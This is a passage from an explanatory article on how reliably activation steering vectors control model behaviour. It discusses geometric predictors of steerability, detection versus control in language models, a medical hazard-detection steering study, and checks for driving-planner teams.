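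All seven prompt types produced vectors that had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. With each, steering still moved the answers to about a third of the test questions the wrong way. For the same concept, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86. Braun's thesis, which extends this work, adds that results from different prompt types mostly agreed on which concepts were steerable but much less on which questions were. An engineer who rebuilds a vector from new examples therefore can't assume that it will fail in the same scenes as the old one.

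### Predicting reliability from the geometry

Braun and colleagues found a better predictor in the activations used to build the vector. A difference-in-means vector is also the average of the differences within each pair of examples. Take four such differences, each of length 5:

(4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3), (4, −3)

Their average is (4, 0). All four point broadly the same way, with a cosine of 0.8 to the average. Now take four others, also of length 5:

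(5, 0), (5, 0), (−3, 4), (−3, −4)

These vectors mostly cancel, leaving an average of (1, 0). Two of them have a cosine of −0.6 with that average, so adding it moves those two examples away from the trait. The mean cosine is only 0.2.

Across the 36 concepts, those with a higher mean cosine tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals. The thesis also divides the typical length of a difference by the length of the vector. This ratio is 5/4 = 1.25 in the first example and 5/1 = 5 in the second. It was close to 2 for the most steerable concepts and above 4 for the least steerable. When the differences have similar lengths, the mean cosine is about one divided by this ratio, so even the most steerable concepts had a mean cosine of only about 0.5. Depending on the prompt type, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions for the six most steerable concepts moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable,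 about half did.

A second predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector:

d′ = (distance between the group averages) / (typical spread within a group)

If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steerable concepts had higher d′ values.

Both checks need only the stored activations, so a team can run them before any steering. But agreement alone is not a reliable guide. In the thesis, prompts with an instruction produced differences that agreed so closely that ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same contrasting instructions, so the differences agreed partly because the text was repeated. Pairs of street scenes could agree for the same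 reason if an image editor had added the same pedestrian to all of them.

Braun's evidence is correlational and comes from one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions. The ratios of 2 and 4 are therefore not thresholds for a driving planner. A team working on a planner would have to find its own thresholds by steering several concepts and comparing the results.

### Detecting a concept without controlling the output

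A classifier that detects a concept in the activations is a much weaker check. In the thesis, classifiers separated even the least steerable concepts almost completely. But they had only 1,000 activations to separate in 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can divide almost any two groups of that size. This result is therefore weak evidence unless the classifier also works on new examples.

Even a classifier that detects a concept perfectly may not yield a useful edit. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma 2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a classifier separated invented names from real ones perfectly, including names left out of its training. But adding the difference-in-means direction between the two made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.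 The equivalent in a driving planner would be a "pedestrian" direction that identifies every pedestrian but makes the car brake less when added.

An edit by Galeone and colleagues worked better. They took a detection direction based on the words that open cautious answers and turned it 15° towards a direction for refusal. Refusals of subtly invented facts rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The edit needed a strength of 15 on Gemma, while similar edits needed 5 on Qwen and 1 on Llama. The angle between the detecting and controlling directions didn't predict steerability, though they had hoped it would.

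*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a check that did predict how well steering works. The check takes the activation from a middle or late layer, runs it directly through the model's output step, and counts how often this gives the right next word. Across 24 concepts, the best score in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. "Continent" scored 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically moved the probability by less than 0.01. A trained classifier was over 93% accurate in every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing.

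Billa's check suits a robot model that outputs action tokens, if the engineer scores activations against those tokens. Häon and colleagues label neurons with a similar calculation, but they use ordinary words such as "slow", which the robot never outputs. A planner that produces a continuous path has no vocabulary to score activations against, so the check can't be applied to it.

### Missed emergencies in medical messages

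The closest parallel to a planner that detects a hazard but doesn't brake comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient cases. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous, for example because of a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144, but a classifier trained on its activations scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (its AUROC).

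The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Basu and colleagues counted an answer as a detection if it contained certain keywords, and a refined version of this count raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The classifier's task was also easier than it seems. A doctor wrote half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, while most harmless cases are real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only whether the doctor wrote a case would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

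Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards. Steerling-8B is a language model with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 concepts, and they overwrote the 20 most relevant to each hazard. They used only the doctor-written cases for this comparison. On Qwen, they raised SAE features associated with hazards. In two other experiments, they added a direction from missed hazards to detected ones.

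| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
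| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

On Steerling, setting the hazard concepts to zero or to a high value gave almost the same results, and editing random concepts worked about as well. Chance may account for many of the changed answers. The unedited model detected 36% of the hazards, and its output was partly random. If it answered every case again with a 36% chance of success, it would fix 36% of its misses and lose 64% of its detections. Editing random concepts fixed 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections. Running the unedited model twice would show how many answers change without any edit.

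The SAE result may reflect a weak SAE. Basu and colleagues trained it on about 63,000 activations from the same 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at once, which is not very sparse. They suggest instead that later layers compensated for the edit.

The directions at layers 22 and 23 are nearly the same edit, and both helped at high strength. At best, steering raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of 144 hazards. The random direction did much worse at a strength of 5, so the gain isn't just from disturbing the model. But Basu and colleagues built the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it may do worse on new cases. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a model that raised the alarm more often about everything would score well in this table.

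*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found a trait that a classifier could read accurately but steering didn't control, and it recommends reporting the classifier's accuracy and the effect of steering together. The driving planner of Gagvani and colleagues showed a similar mismatch, as the sign of a feature's visual response matched its effect on braking in only 61% of cases.

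### Checks for a driving or robotics team

Before steering, a team can compute the mean cosine and d′ from its stored pairs. The pairs should come from varied scenes, so that agreement doesn't just reflect a shared background. If the differences point in different directions, the team can split the concept, for example into crossing and waiting pedestrians, and check each part separately.

The next check is to run the edit at several strengths and calculate a slope for every scene. Sorting the scenes by speed, lighting and the pedestrian's position would expose a bias like the one between options A and B. Detecting rare reversals requires many scenes. Even if none of 300 independent scenes moves the wrong way, the true share of reversals could still be as high as about 1%. Frames from the same drive are not independent, so 300 frames from a few drives are equivalent to far fewer than 300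 scenes.

A table like the one for the medical cases would also be useful, listing the reactions to hazards that the edit fixed, the correct reactions it broke and the false alarms it added. The team should also run the same scenes with an equally strong edit in a random direction. If the planner samples its paths at random, the team also needs a second unedited run for comparison.

*DiMaS* (2026) tests transfer on robot arms by applying an edit first to new starting positions, then to new tasks from the same collection, and finally to a different collection. Encouragingly, the steering effect persisted at every level. An edit learned from many tasks worked more consistently than one learned from a single task.

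If an edit fails these checks but a classifier detects the hazard reliably on new scenes, Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier as a separate monitor. In a car, it could trigger an independent braking system without changing the planner's activations. The main difficulty would be false alarms. If a hazard appears in one frame in 1,000, a monitor that catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of other frames would raise more than 50 false alarms for every hazard it caught.
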